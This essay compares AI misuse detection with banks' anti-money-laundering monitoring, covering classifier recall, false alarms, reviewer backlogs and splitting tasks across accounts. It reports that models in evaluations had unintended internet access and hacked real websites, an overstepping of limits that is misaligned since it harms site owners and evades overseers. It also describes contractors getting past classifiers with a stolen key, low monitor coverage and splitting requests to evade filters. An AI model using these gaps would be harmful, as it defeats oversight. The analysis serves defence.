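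Project Aurora, which published its results in 2023, created artificial payment data and hid known laundering schemes in it. The researchers compared what banks could detect alone and by combining information within a country and across borders. They used software that examines the network of payments between accounts, and privacy technologies that let banks analyse patterns together without simply handing over customers' records. The combined approach detected up to three times as many complex schemes and cut false positives by up to 80%.

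Project Hertha, with the Bank of England, tested what the operator of a payment system could find by analysing payments between many banks, without asking the banks to pool their data. Its artificial data, published in 2025, covered about 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. With the operator's analysis, banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they otherwise would have, and the improvement was 26% for unfamiliar patterns of crime.

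Hertha's gain is much smaller than Aurora's, but the two are not directly comparable because Aurora's headline figure is a maximum for complex schemes, while Hertha measured what one additional viewpoint adds to the banks' own monitoring. Both projects could calculate recall because the researchers had planted the crimes and knew where they all were. For the same reason, the results apply only to the kinds of laundering that the researchers thought to simulate. Real launderers would also change their behaviour once they knew that banks were sharing information.

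Real sharing has produced more modest results. UK Finance's members exchanged more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million. Those savings equal about 0.3% of the unauthorised fraud that banks prevented, though the records may have helped in ways the savings figure doesn't capture.

AI companies have a similar problem when someone sends the harmless parts of a project to one model and the suspicious parts to another. For example, the life-science platform sent its biology prompts elsewhere whenever Claude would refuse them. Each company saw only some of the requests, and no AI company has a position like that of Hertha's payment operator, where it would see them all.

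### Eleven months without a filter

The closest thing to a direct test of both methods on AI traffic happened by accident. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers failed to run on 133 million contractor exchanges because the traffic carried a marker meant only for internal use. A later search of the transcripts by Claude Sonnet 5 turned up mostly work by Anthropic's own teams and red-teamers, and no clearly concerning misuse.

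The contractors were not an especially safe group. According to The Next Web, Anthropic left the vetting to its vendors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the people Anthropic's safeguards against known weapons are meant to stop. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating fixed answers. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of the vendors before April 2026.

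For blocking, the lapse shows that a classifier's test results apply only to the traffic it actually checks:

overall recall = share of misuse that passes through the filter × recall on that traffic

If a filter checks only 90% of misuse and catches 95% of what it checks, its overall recall is 85.5%. On the contractor platforms, recall was zero, regardless of what red-teamers had found elsewhere. thezvi similarly argues that someone who says they got past the classifiers may have gone around them without a jailbreak.

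A second incident on the same platforms was deliberate. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes. Staff then reviewed the logs, which helped establish what the contractors had done but had not alerted Anthropic to the misuse.

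### What log review can miss

Log review has coverage problems too. ai.rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all took place on traffic of which its monitor reads only 0.2%. If a monitor picks requests at random, its chance of reading at least one of *k* harmful requests is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^k

The chance that the monitor reads at least one request is 0.2% for a single request, 18% for a hundred and 63% for five hundred. The monitor must also recognise the misuse when it reads it. Sampling at this rate may reveal a long campaign, but it will almost certainly miss a single dangerous answer.

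Reducing false alarms can lower recall further. Anthropic's internal monitoring has a second stage that filters the first stage's alerts before staff see them. thezvi notes that this stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discards most of the true positives. Results might differ in a search for malicious users.

A complete log is also of little use until someone searches it for the right thing. In Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to thezvi, the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs.

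The search of the contractor transcripts avoided the sampling problem, because Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. But its recall is unknown. Staff checked some of the flagged transcripts by hand, which would reveal false alarms but not misses. To find misses, they would need to read transcripts that Sonnet 5 had passed as harmless, and misuse is so rare that they could conclude little even from a large sample. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* items contains no misuse, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. If staff had read 10,000 random exchanges and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 40,000 of the 133 million.

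The red-teaming transcripts offer a better test. Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of them. If Anthropic counted how many red-teaming conversations drew out dangerous biology, it could calculate the share of those that Sonnet 5 flagged. That would measure recall, at least against the attacks its red-teamers used.

Sonnet 5's search also probably targeted a smaller and more serious set of cases than the missing filter would have stopped. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer classifiers would refuse about 0.05% of ordinary queries. At that rate, they would have refused about 66,000 of the 133 million exchanges, while Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts. The comparison is rough because contractors' work differs from ordinary use and one transcript can contain many exchanges.

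Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that a novice would need repeated help over weeks to build a biological weapon. thezvi partly disagrees, because someone may be stuck on one problem that a single good answer would solve. If so, short conversations are less reassuring, and Anthropic's case depends more on Sonnet 5's recall, which is unknown.

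The lapse doesn't show which method catches more misuse, because there was no confirmed misuse for either to catch. The clean result also doesn't suggest that the filter is unnecessary, since contractors doing paid tasks may behave quite differently from the public. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it has not found.

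## False alarms and the people who review them

A company can usually catch more misuse by flagging more activity, but staff then have to review what it flags. In log review, the number of alerts staff can review may limit the results more than the classifier does. Banks know this problem well because they review millions of alerts a year, most of which lead to no further action.

### A billion exchanges a day

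Suppose an AI service handles one billion exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are misuse. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 950 of the harmful exchanges, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,999,000 harmless ones, or about a million. Its precision is therefore about 0.1%, or about one real case in every thousand alerts.

At ten minutes per alert, one day's alerts would take about 167,000 hours to review. That would require almost 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Each would close 48 alerts per shift and come across a real case about once in 22 shifts.

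If the company puts every alert through a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks err independently, the second check upholds about 900 of the 950 real cases and only 1,000 of the million false alarms. That leaves about 1,900 alerts, of which 47% are real, and reviewing them takes 317 hours, or about 40 people. The company also loses 48 real cases that the first check caught.

Most of this improvement depends on the two checks raising false alarms independently, which is unlikely in practice. Two classifiers would flag a novelist's question about poisons for much the same reasons. The table shows what happens if the second check still confirms 95% of the real cases but repeats more of the first check's false alarms.

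| False alarms that the second check repeats | Alerts left per day | Share that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1,900 | 47% | 317 hours |
| 1% | 10,900 | 8% | 1,800 hours |
| 10% | 100,900 | 0.9% | 16,800 hours |
| 100% | 1,000,900 | 0.09% | 166,800 hours |

The second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, so about 0.5% of them remain. That is more than five times as many as the independent check in the example would leave.

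### Alarms that nobody believes

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that each day writes a million log records and suffers two attacks. Each attack leaves traces in ten records, so two records in every 100,000 belong to an attack.

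Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of attacks, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if the false-positive rate rose to one in 1,000, only 2% of the alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers produce more records while the number of attacks is unlikely to grow as quickly.

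Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, and relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. By that standard, even the 47% precision of the double-checked example is too low. The comparison may be too pessimistic for a bank or an AI company, where reading alerts is the reviewer's whole job and a manager can check the work. Still, someone who has closed several hundred false alarms in a row will probably expect the next one to be false too.

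### What banks' alerts lead to

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks in the United States, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 banks of all sizes for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). One of those 11, a community bank with just over $500 million in assets, is an example of how few alerts may survive review.

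| | 19 large banks, 2017 | One community bank, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | About 16 million | About 7,000 |
| Investigations opened | Not given | 60 |
| SARs filed | Over 640,000 | 9 |
| SARs per 100 alerts | 4 | 0.13 |

The 4% is probably too high. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) points out that the survey counted only money-laundering alerts, whereas the SARs also covered fraud. Neither ratio measures true precision, because a SAR records a suspicion, not a proven crime. Surveyed banks that tracked follow-up said that the authorities followed up on a median of 4% of their SARs.

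Sanctions screening has a similar problem, although it is a blocking control. When the surveyed banks screened payments and customers against the US sanctions lists, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or four in ten million. Some banks found no true matches among their customers. Blocking therefore also needs reviewers whenever a person must clear a held payment.

The volume of reports keeps growing. US institutions filed about 2.75 million SARs in 2019. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they filed 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2025, but these need much less judgement because a bank must file one for any cash transaction above $10,000.

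### How long a review takes

FinCEN divides the work behind a SAR into six stages. A bank runs its monitoring system, reviews the alerts, builds cases from the ones that look real, decides each case, documents any decision not to file, and files reports on the rest. For its 2020 estimate, FinCEN assumed that deciding a new case takes 20 minutes and documenting a decision not to file takes another 25.

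FinCEN left out the first three stages, including the review of alerts, because it lacked the data. GAO's figures for the community bank allow a rough estimate. The bank spent an average of $4,088 on each of its nine SARs, or about $36,800 in total, including the cost of the alerts that led to no SAR. That is $5.26 for each of 7,000 alerts. At FinCEN's average labour cost of $37.79 an hour, $5.26 would pay for about eight minutes of work, close to the ten minutes in the worked example.

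The time a report takes can differ greatly from the average. GAO found that one small bank needed about 80 hours for each of two reports on possible fraud involving older customers. Another bank, which mostly reported structuring, spent less than two hours on each structuring report.

Estimates of the total effort per SAR differ by a factor of about eleven. FinCEN kept its earlier estimate of 1.98 hours in the *Supporting Statement* for its 2024 renewal of the reporting rules. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) argued for 21.41 hours. It surveyed large banks and divided the annual working hours of their SAR-related staff by the number of SARs they filed. FinCEN replied that the survey covered only 15 banks, all with at least $100 billion in assets, and did not break the hours down by task.

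Both figures could be right, because FinCEN's excludes the review of alerts, while the banks' method counts the time spent on every false alarm as part of the time spent on the few alerts that become reports. GAO's data also suggest that most of the work comes before filing. About 83% of the 11 banks' SAR costs went to monitoring and investigating alerts, and only about 7% to completing and filing the reports. Better software for writing reports would therefore save much less than a lower false-positive rate.

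### Block's backlog

Block runs Cash App, a service for sending money by phone. On 10 April 2025 it agreed to pay $40 million to settle a case with the New York State Department of Financial Services. The department's *Consent Order* (2025) found that Block's backlog of unreviewed monitoring alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020.

The regulator gave two main reasons for the delays. Block had failed to predict how many more alerts its growing customer base would generate, and therefore how many more staff it would need. It had also introduced new monitoring tools, which improved detection but made the delays worse by producing more alerts.

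Under Block's own procedures, analysts had 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to file a report. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days to begin an investigation and 129 days to file a report. It filed some reports more than a year after the alert. The regulator noted that suspicious activity could continue on the platform during these delays.

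A small shortage of staff can produce a backlog of this size. If Block's queue grew by 151,000 alerts over about two years, roughly 200 more alerts arrived each day than analysts closed. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about 34 hours, or four or five extra people working every day. The order doesn't give the review time for Block's alerts, so the true shortfall may have been several times larger. Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025) quotes a statement from Block that it had since put significant resources into improving compliance.

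A bank can avoid a backlog by generating fewer alerts, but that can be worse. Cheung, a reporter for S&P Global Market Intelligence, described the case of US Bank, whose parent company received a $613 million penalty in 2018. FinCEN found that the bank had capped the number of alerts to match its staffing. Managers can measure a backlog and analysts can return to it, but a cap leaves the bank with no list of the suspicious activity it chose not to examine.

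### When fines produce too many reports

Penalties for missed cases can encourage banks to report too much. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of this problem. In the model, a bank examines a payment, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank reported the payment, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

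The bank therefore reports whenever the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of reporting:

probability of laundering × probability that the government proves it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose that 1% of payments are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A payment with a high signal then has about an 8% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal about 0.1%. If a report costs the bank $50 and the government proves 10% of unreported laundering, the bank reports high-signal payments once the fine exceeds about $6,000. Above about $446,000, it reports low-signal payments too. Only 1% of reported payments are then laundering, the same as for payments in general, so the government learns nothing from a report.

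These numbers are invented, and they hold the government's effort fixed, whereas in the full model the government adjusts it, but the principle is the same. As Takáts wrote in the version published in 2011, "more reports can mean less information," so too high a fine destroys the information the government wants. Some fine is still necessary, because without one the bank has no reason to monitor.

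Takáts recommends lower fines and possibly a fee for each report, so that the bank bears some of the cost of a false alarm. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm gives the government reason to investigate harder, which makes it more likely to discover an unreported case, so the same fine would put more pressure on the bank to report.

### Do banks really cry wolf?

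Takáts cited US evidence that fines and reports had both risen over the previous decade while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This fits the model but is weak support for it, since prosecutions can fall for many other reasons, such as a change in police priorities. Baer (2017), testifying for a banking industry that wanted lighter rules, described a similar incentive. He told a US House committee that compliance officers had "powerful incentives" to trigger alerts and file SARs defensively, because nobody measured whether the reports were useful.

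Research from Europe is divided. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that in most countries the number of reports had increased and their quality had fallen, despite reforms intended to prevent this. The Netherlands was an exception.

Two studies of Italy disagree about the quality of the additional reports banks file under pressure to report. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections, using other banks to account for general trends. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, studied the period from 2009 to 2012, after Italy told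 banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that false reports had probably increased while missed cases had decreased, so the system deterred more laundering but was less accurate.

Gara and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the authorities put pressure on a bank. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues could not observe the fall in missed cases, so they inferred it from their model. They also assumed that Italy's financial intelligence unit judges every report correctly, although an overloaded unit might dismiss a good one. Neither study refutes Takáts's argument, under which more pressure should improve reporting until fines become excessive. Italian banks may not have reached that point.

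The extreme case, in which banks report everything, has clearly not happened in the United States. The large banks in the 2018 survey closed the great majority of their alerts without filing a report. The evidence is stronger for a milder version of the theory, in which one-sided penalties lead banks to report too much but still use judgement. A law that fined AI companies for failing to report misuse, but never for useless reports, would give them the same incentive to report too much.

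### Reviewing a day of Twitter

Social media companies also have to find rare harmful text among mostly ordinary messages. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label a sample of 540,000. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

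The researchers then tested whether software could do better, but no classifier reached both high precision and high recall at any threshold. Many of the false alarms were insults that did not target a protected group, or tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets, and put about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. A company could therefore have moderators review the highest-scoring tweets first.

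Tonneau and colleagues simulated this approach, ranking tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they had attracted in their first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, reviewers would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers deliberately assumed slow, expensive reviews, so the real cost might be lower. They conclude that the main obstacle was the number of people the company chose to employ, rather than the technology.

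Ranking would help an AI company less if misuse is much rarer than hateful tweets. By the study's averages, about one in 22 top-ranked tweets would be hateful. In the example with a billion exchanges and 1,000 cases of misuse, a classifier that ranked equally well would put 500 real cases among the 32 million top-ranked exchanges, or one in 64,000. An AI company also can't rank private conversations by how many people have seen them. It would have to rank them by the damage they could do, which is harder to judge after ten minutes.

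### What a clean test result can hide

A classifier may seem to produce no false alarms because its test was too small. Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms used by young people. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the October study. The test used 2,332 invented messages, about half of them harmful, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of the two with other languages.

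In English, the service caught 84.9–94.1% of the harmful messages, depending on the type of harm, and wrongly flagged 0–4.3% of the harmless ones. Because half the test messages were harmful, its precision (the share of flagged messages that were harmful) was 96–100%. Using the pessimistic end of the statistical margin for both error rates, Tuzhykov calculated that precision might fall to 8.3–20.0% if only 1% of messages were harmful.

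Even the three detectors with no false alarms in English had a lower bound on precision of only about 20%. Each was tested on roughly 117 harmless messages, too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 3.2%. At 1% prevalence, that rate would mean about four false alarms for every real case detected. Precision on ordinary traffic may well be higher, because these are lower bounds and the harmless messages were deliberately difficult.

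### Can models do the reviewing?

A language model can read a million alerts in a day. Reviewing them would cost about $50,000 even at a hundred times Clio's price per conversation, compared with $6.3 million for human reviewers at FinCEN's average labour cost. Models can therefore remove the shortage of reading time, but whether they remove the bottleneck in review depends on the errors they make.

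Anthropic's search of its contractors' transcripts is encouraging because staff had to read fewer than a hundred after Claude Sonnet 5 screened them. But Anthropic could set aside most of the flagged transcripts because it knew its own teams and red-teamers had produced them. It could not do that in a search of the public's conversations.

In the Twitter study, GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. Newer models may do better, but Tonneau and colleagues found that even trained annotators agreed only moderately about what counted as hateful. A better model cannot settle a case if the policy is unclear. The researchers recommend using AI to prioritize posts for human review and leaving the decisions to the reviewers.

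Automated decisions may also be inconsistent. When Tuzhykov ran the same version of the service on the same messages three times, 3.2% of them received a different decision in at least one run. A company could run a model reviewer several times and send people only the alerts that got different decisions. At that rate, a million alerts a day would still leave people 32,000 to review, or about 5,300 hours of work. Repeated runs also don't reveal mistakes the model makes every time. The service caught 95.1% of messages written by perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports by third parties that someone else was in danger. Tuzhykov tested it without its settings for such reports, which might have helped.

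Spot checks are unlikely to reveal such mistakes. If a model reviewer closed 999,000 of the million alerts in the worked example, including 48 real cases, staff who spent about 1,700 hours reading a random 10,000 of the closed alerts would more likely than not find none of the 48.

Model reviewers therefore make it practical to examine far more alerts, but people still have to handle the disputed cases and test the model.

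### A false alert or a false refusal

The same false-positive rate has different consequences for real-time blocking and for detection afterwards. In the worked example, the classifier raises about 1,050 false alarms for every case of misuse it catches. If people spend ten minutes reviewing each one, the company pays about $6,600 per real case. That is within the range GAO found for a single suspicious activity report (SAR), from about $300 to $18,000. With an independent second check, the cost falls to about $13 per real case.

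If the company blocks the exchanges instead, it spends almost nothing on review, but about 1,050 users lose an answer for each misuser it stops. If each of those users spends two minutes rewording the question, blocking takes up about a fifth as much of people's time as human review would. But a toxicologist who cannot get an answer however they phrase the question loses much more than two minutes.

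The company has a stronger incentive to reduce false alerts than false refusals. It pays the people who review alerts and can see their backlog, but a user who gives up after a refusal may never complain. The company can partly correct for this by testing how often its system refuses ordinary traffic, as Anthropic has done.

When reviewers are already busy, each false alert also delays every alert behind it in the queue, including the real ones. This is how Block came to take 129 days to file a report. Because a false refusal by an automated filter doesn't delay the next refusal, the filter can operate with a false-positive rate that would overwhelm a team of reviewers, provided the harm it prevents justifies turning away so many honest users.

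## Misuse spread over many requests and accounts

Someone who knows that a control judges each transaction or request separately can divide a large project into small pieces. US banks have faced this problem since the 1970s, when the government began requiring reports of large cash transactions. They responded by adding up each customer's transactions. An AI company can likewise review a user's requests together, and this may help it more than a more accurate filter for single requests. But it has to know which accounts are linked, and it cannot see the accounts a user holds with its rivals.

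### The $10,000 rule and the law against avoiding it

A US bank must file a currency transaction report when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Filing a currency transaction report doesn't imply wrongdoing, but it gives the government the customer's name. A customer who wants to avoid this can deposit $9,000 today and $9,000 next week, a practice called structuring.

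Congress outlawed structuring in 1986 because several federal appeals courts did not regard it as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324) forbids splitting a transaction, or helping someone else split one, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

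The money itself can be legal, as it apparently was in the best-known case. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque. Banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

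A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The law then punished only "willful" violations, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. The majority considered structuring "not inevitably nefarious" because a shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars.

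Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. In September 1994 Congress removed the word "willfully" for this offence, so prosecutors now need only prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

Banks still can't infer that purpose from the amounts alone. FFIEC's *Appendix G* tells bank examiners not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. FinCEN (2025) and the federal bank regulators said last October that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report (SAR).

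### How people respond to a threshold

People have long split payments to stay below a limit. The Supreme Court recalled an 1862 tax of two cents on cheques of $20 or more, which a careful person could avoid by writing two cheques for $10. Many of the bankers GAO interviewed said that some customers cancel or split large cash transactions because they are uncomfortable giving personal details.

FinCEN counted more than 500,000 SARs about structuring in 2023, roughly 11% of the 4.6 million that institutions filed that fiscal year. *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (Anthony, 2026), congressional testimony by a critic of the reporting system, also lists transactions below the $10,000 threshold among the most common reasons for a SAR.

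These counts show that banks often suspect structuring, but not how often it happens. Banks look for amounts just under $10,000, so they find many, including the shopkeeper's. A better test would count all cash deposits by size and look for an excess just below $10,000, which would not depend on anyone's suspicion.

It is also hard to predict how people would respond to a new threshold, since the national one has not changed in more than 50 years. GAO estimates that a threshold of $20,000 would have cut currency transaction reports by 65% in fiscal year 2023. But it applied the new threshold to reports that banks had already filed, so the estimate doesn't account for changes in behaviour. Some customers who now split a $15,000 deposit would probably deposit it all at once, while launderers could start making deposits of $19,000.

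The question may soon have a practical answer. A Senate bill would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). In July, lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*, 2026).

In 2025 FinCEN lowered the reporting threshold in one region, ordering certain businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. Anthony says one small business expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. After courts in Texas and California issued injunctions, FinCEN reissued the order with a $1,000 threshold and a larger area. Anthony predicts that such orders will push customers into illegal markets but gives no figures to show that they have.

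An AI company that makes its filter more sensitive to each request faces the same trade-off. The filter raises more false alarms, and a determined user can respond by splitting the task into even smaller pieces.

### How banks add up the pieces

In 1987 the Treasury told banks to combine related cash transactions. The current rule, the eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to count all its US branches together and to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a day. In FinCEN's example, someone deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. The bank must file a report if it knows that the same person made both deposits.

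This rule covers only one day, whereas the crime of structuring can extend over many days and several banks. To find the longer schemes, banks rely on transaction monitoring and staff who notice small clues. The FFIEC suggests looking for money orders with consecutive serial numbers, the same handwriting or the same stamped mark. Anthropic's investigators similarly link accounts through shared login records.

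Not all banks collect the information needed to make these links. Some that GAO interviewed identify everyone who hands over cash, and one large bank does so for amounts of $500 or more. Three other large banks don't identify the person for amounts below $10,000, so they may be unable to connect several small deposits by someone who isn't a customer.

Combining too much in one report also causes problems. One large bank encountered currency transaction reports naming more than 750 parties. More than half of the state and local police agencies GAO interviewed said that very large combined reports can be hard to review and are not necessarily useful. Some federal officials said these reports can mix unrelated transactions, making it hard to trace the money.

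The biggest gap in monitoring is activity spread across banks. Each bank Ratzlaf visited handled one purchase below the limit and could not have found the others by adding up its own transactions. Redhead thinks transaction monitoring performs poorly partly because each institution searches only its own data for suspicious patterns. He expects monitoring across the whole payment network to work better, as it did in the simulations in Projects Aurora and Hertha.

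### Twenty faint signals

A simple calculation shows how much the links matter. Suppose that one user in a million is a misuser, and that each request in a series is twice as likely to come from a misuser as from a harmless user. If the requests are independent, then after *n* of them:

odds of misuse = starting odds × 2ⁿ

After one request, the probability of misuse is about two in a million, which is too low for a filter to act on. Each request doubles the odds, so 20 requests multiply them by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and raise the probability to about 51%.

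If the same person spreads the 20 requests evenly over five accounts, and the company can't link the accounts, each account shows only four requests. The odds for each account grow by a factor of 16, which makes the probability about 0.002%.

| Unlinked accounts | Requests in each | Probability of misuse for each account | Ratio per request needed to restore 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 51% | 2 |
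| 2 | 10 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.002% | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0004% | 1,024 |

The last column shows how much better the filter would have to be to make up for not linking the accounts. With five accounts, each request would have to be 32 times as likely to come from a misuser, instead of twice as likely. Improving the filter from a ratio of two to a ratio of four would raise the probability for each account only to about 0.03%, while linking the five accounts would raise it to 51% with the existing filter. Linking only some of the accounts also helps, because each additional one multiplies the odds by 16.

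### Where the example breaks down

An error in the ratio that hardly matters for one request can make the result badly wrong after 20, because the company multiplies by the ratio once for each request. If each request is really only 1.5 times as likely to come from a misuser, the probability after 20 requests is about 0.3%, but a company that assumed a ratio of two would calculate 51%.

Real requests are not independent either. If one user in 10,000 is a security professional whose requests look exactly like a misuser's, there are about 100 such professionals for every misuser. The probability that a user with this pattern is a misuser then never rises above about 1%, however many requests the company adds up. To separate the two groups, the company needs a different kind of evidence, such as a check on who the user is and who they work for.

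The example also simplifies the accounts in two ways, though neither changes the lesson. If each misuser has five accounts, the base rate for each account is about five times higher, which raises the 0.002% to 0.008%. Most misusers also send ordinary requests, which lower the estimate, so a real company would need more than 20 requests to become equally suspicious.

Linking requests and accounts matters most when a project is long and each step looks nearly innocent. If a single answer could give someone a crucial part of a weapon, there may be no series of requests to link, and an accurate filter for that one request is more useful than linking.

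### What the AI cases show

In the Moscow procurement case that Anthropic described, each request looked mundane, but the evidence did not build up evenly from many faint signals as it does in the calculation. The user's briefings about getting around trade controls revealed far more than anything else and explained every other request. Links between accounts still mattered, because if the user had written the briefings from a separate account, the first account would have held only routine paperwork. A monitor that merely added up scores would have counted the briefings as a few more points, without using them to reinterpret the other requests.

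Accounts with different owners can also be part of the same operation. Anthropic's September report describes several groups of criminals, each with its own tools and ways of working. Investigators compared the groups' methods and aims and concluded that they all belonged to one operation, run by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment to keep it private.

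In the same case, an attacker spent about three weeks using an API key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations. Adding up all the activity on that key would mix the thief's requests with the legitimate customer's, which could hide the attack or cast suspicion on the victim. The company would therefore have to separate activity within a key as well as combine it across accounts. The same problem arises with the relay account that resold Claude to more than a dozen customers.

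Linking accounts by mistake can harm innocent people. If five unrelated colleagues share an office network and each sends four slightly suspicious requests, a company that treats them as one person will calculate a 51% probability of misuse. The company should therefore require stronger evidence of a link to close an account than to send it to a reviewer.

### A filter can keep score too

A real-time filter can combine evidence from many requests by keeping a running score for each user, though supporters of log review sometimes assume that only log review can do this because a filter sees one request at a time. For example, a request twice as likely to come from a misuser as from an ordinary user would add one point, a request four times as likely would add two, and an ordinary request would subtract a little. The system would check the total before answering and block the user at 20 points.

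Such a system could have very few false alarms. If the ratios are accurate, the chance that a harmless user *ever* reaches 20 points is at most one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Inaccurate ratios could cause many more false alarms. A naive score, for example, would block all of the security professionals.

Some blocking controls already take past activity into account. Card-fraud scoring uses a cardholder's past spending, and OpenAI's response to a high-risk request depends partly on what the requesting organisation has sent before.

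There is some test evidence that context helps a filter, although the filter tested had a much shorter memory. Red-teamers found vulnerabilities less often in Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the prompt, than in the earlier pair of classifiers. But they found too few vulnerabilities for a firm comparison, and reading an exchange is much easier than recognising a project spread over several weeks. To test a longer memory, researchers would have to plant such projects in ordinary traffic, splitting some between accounts, and measure both how many projects the system stopped and how many harmless users it blocked.

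A running score has two weaknesses that log review does not share. First, a total of 12 points does not show what the user asked, so a company that later discovers a new kind of misuse has to search the stored conversations for earlier cases, if it was allowed to keep them. Second, a filter has little time to work out which accounts are linked, and the best clues often come from slow investigation.

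The two methods can divide this work. Investigators find links between accounts in the logs and give them to the filter, which then adds the accounts' scores together. In the example, the five accounts have four points each, so linking them brings the total to 20 and the filter can block the next request from any of them. By then the user has already received 20 answers, so a running score limits a long project but can't prevent its early stages.

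### What banks can see and AI companies cannot

Cash is unusually easy to add up, since two deposits of $6,000 make $12,000. There is no fixed amount of danger in a combination of two innocent questions, so an AI company has to estimate how much each request should count. The calculation above shows how badly small errors in that estimate can mislead the company.

Banks also know more about how their customers are connected. A transfer has a sender and a recipient, so a bank can follow money from one account to another, whereas a prompt usually has no recipient. A bank has also checked its customers' legal names, while an AI company may know only an email address and a payment method.

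AI companies have an advantage over banks because they see content. A bank looking at payments to a parts supplier can't read the buyer's briefings to a director, but Anthropic could, and one candid sentence may reveal more about the buyer's intent than a year of payments.

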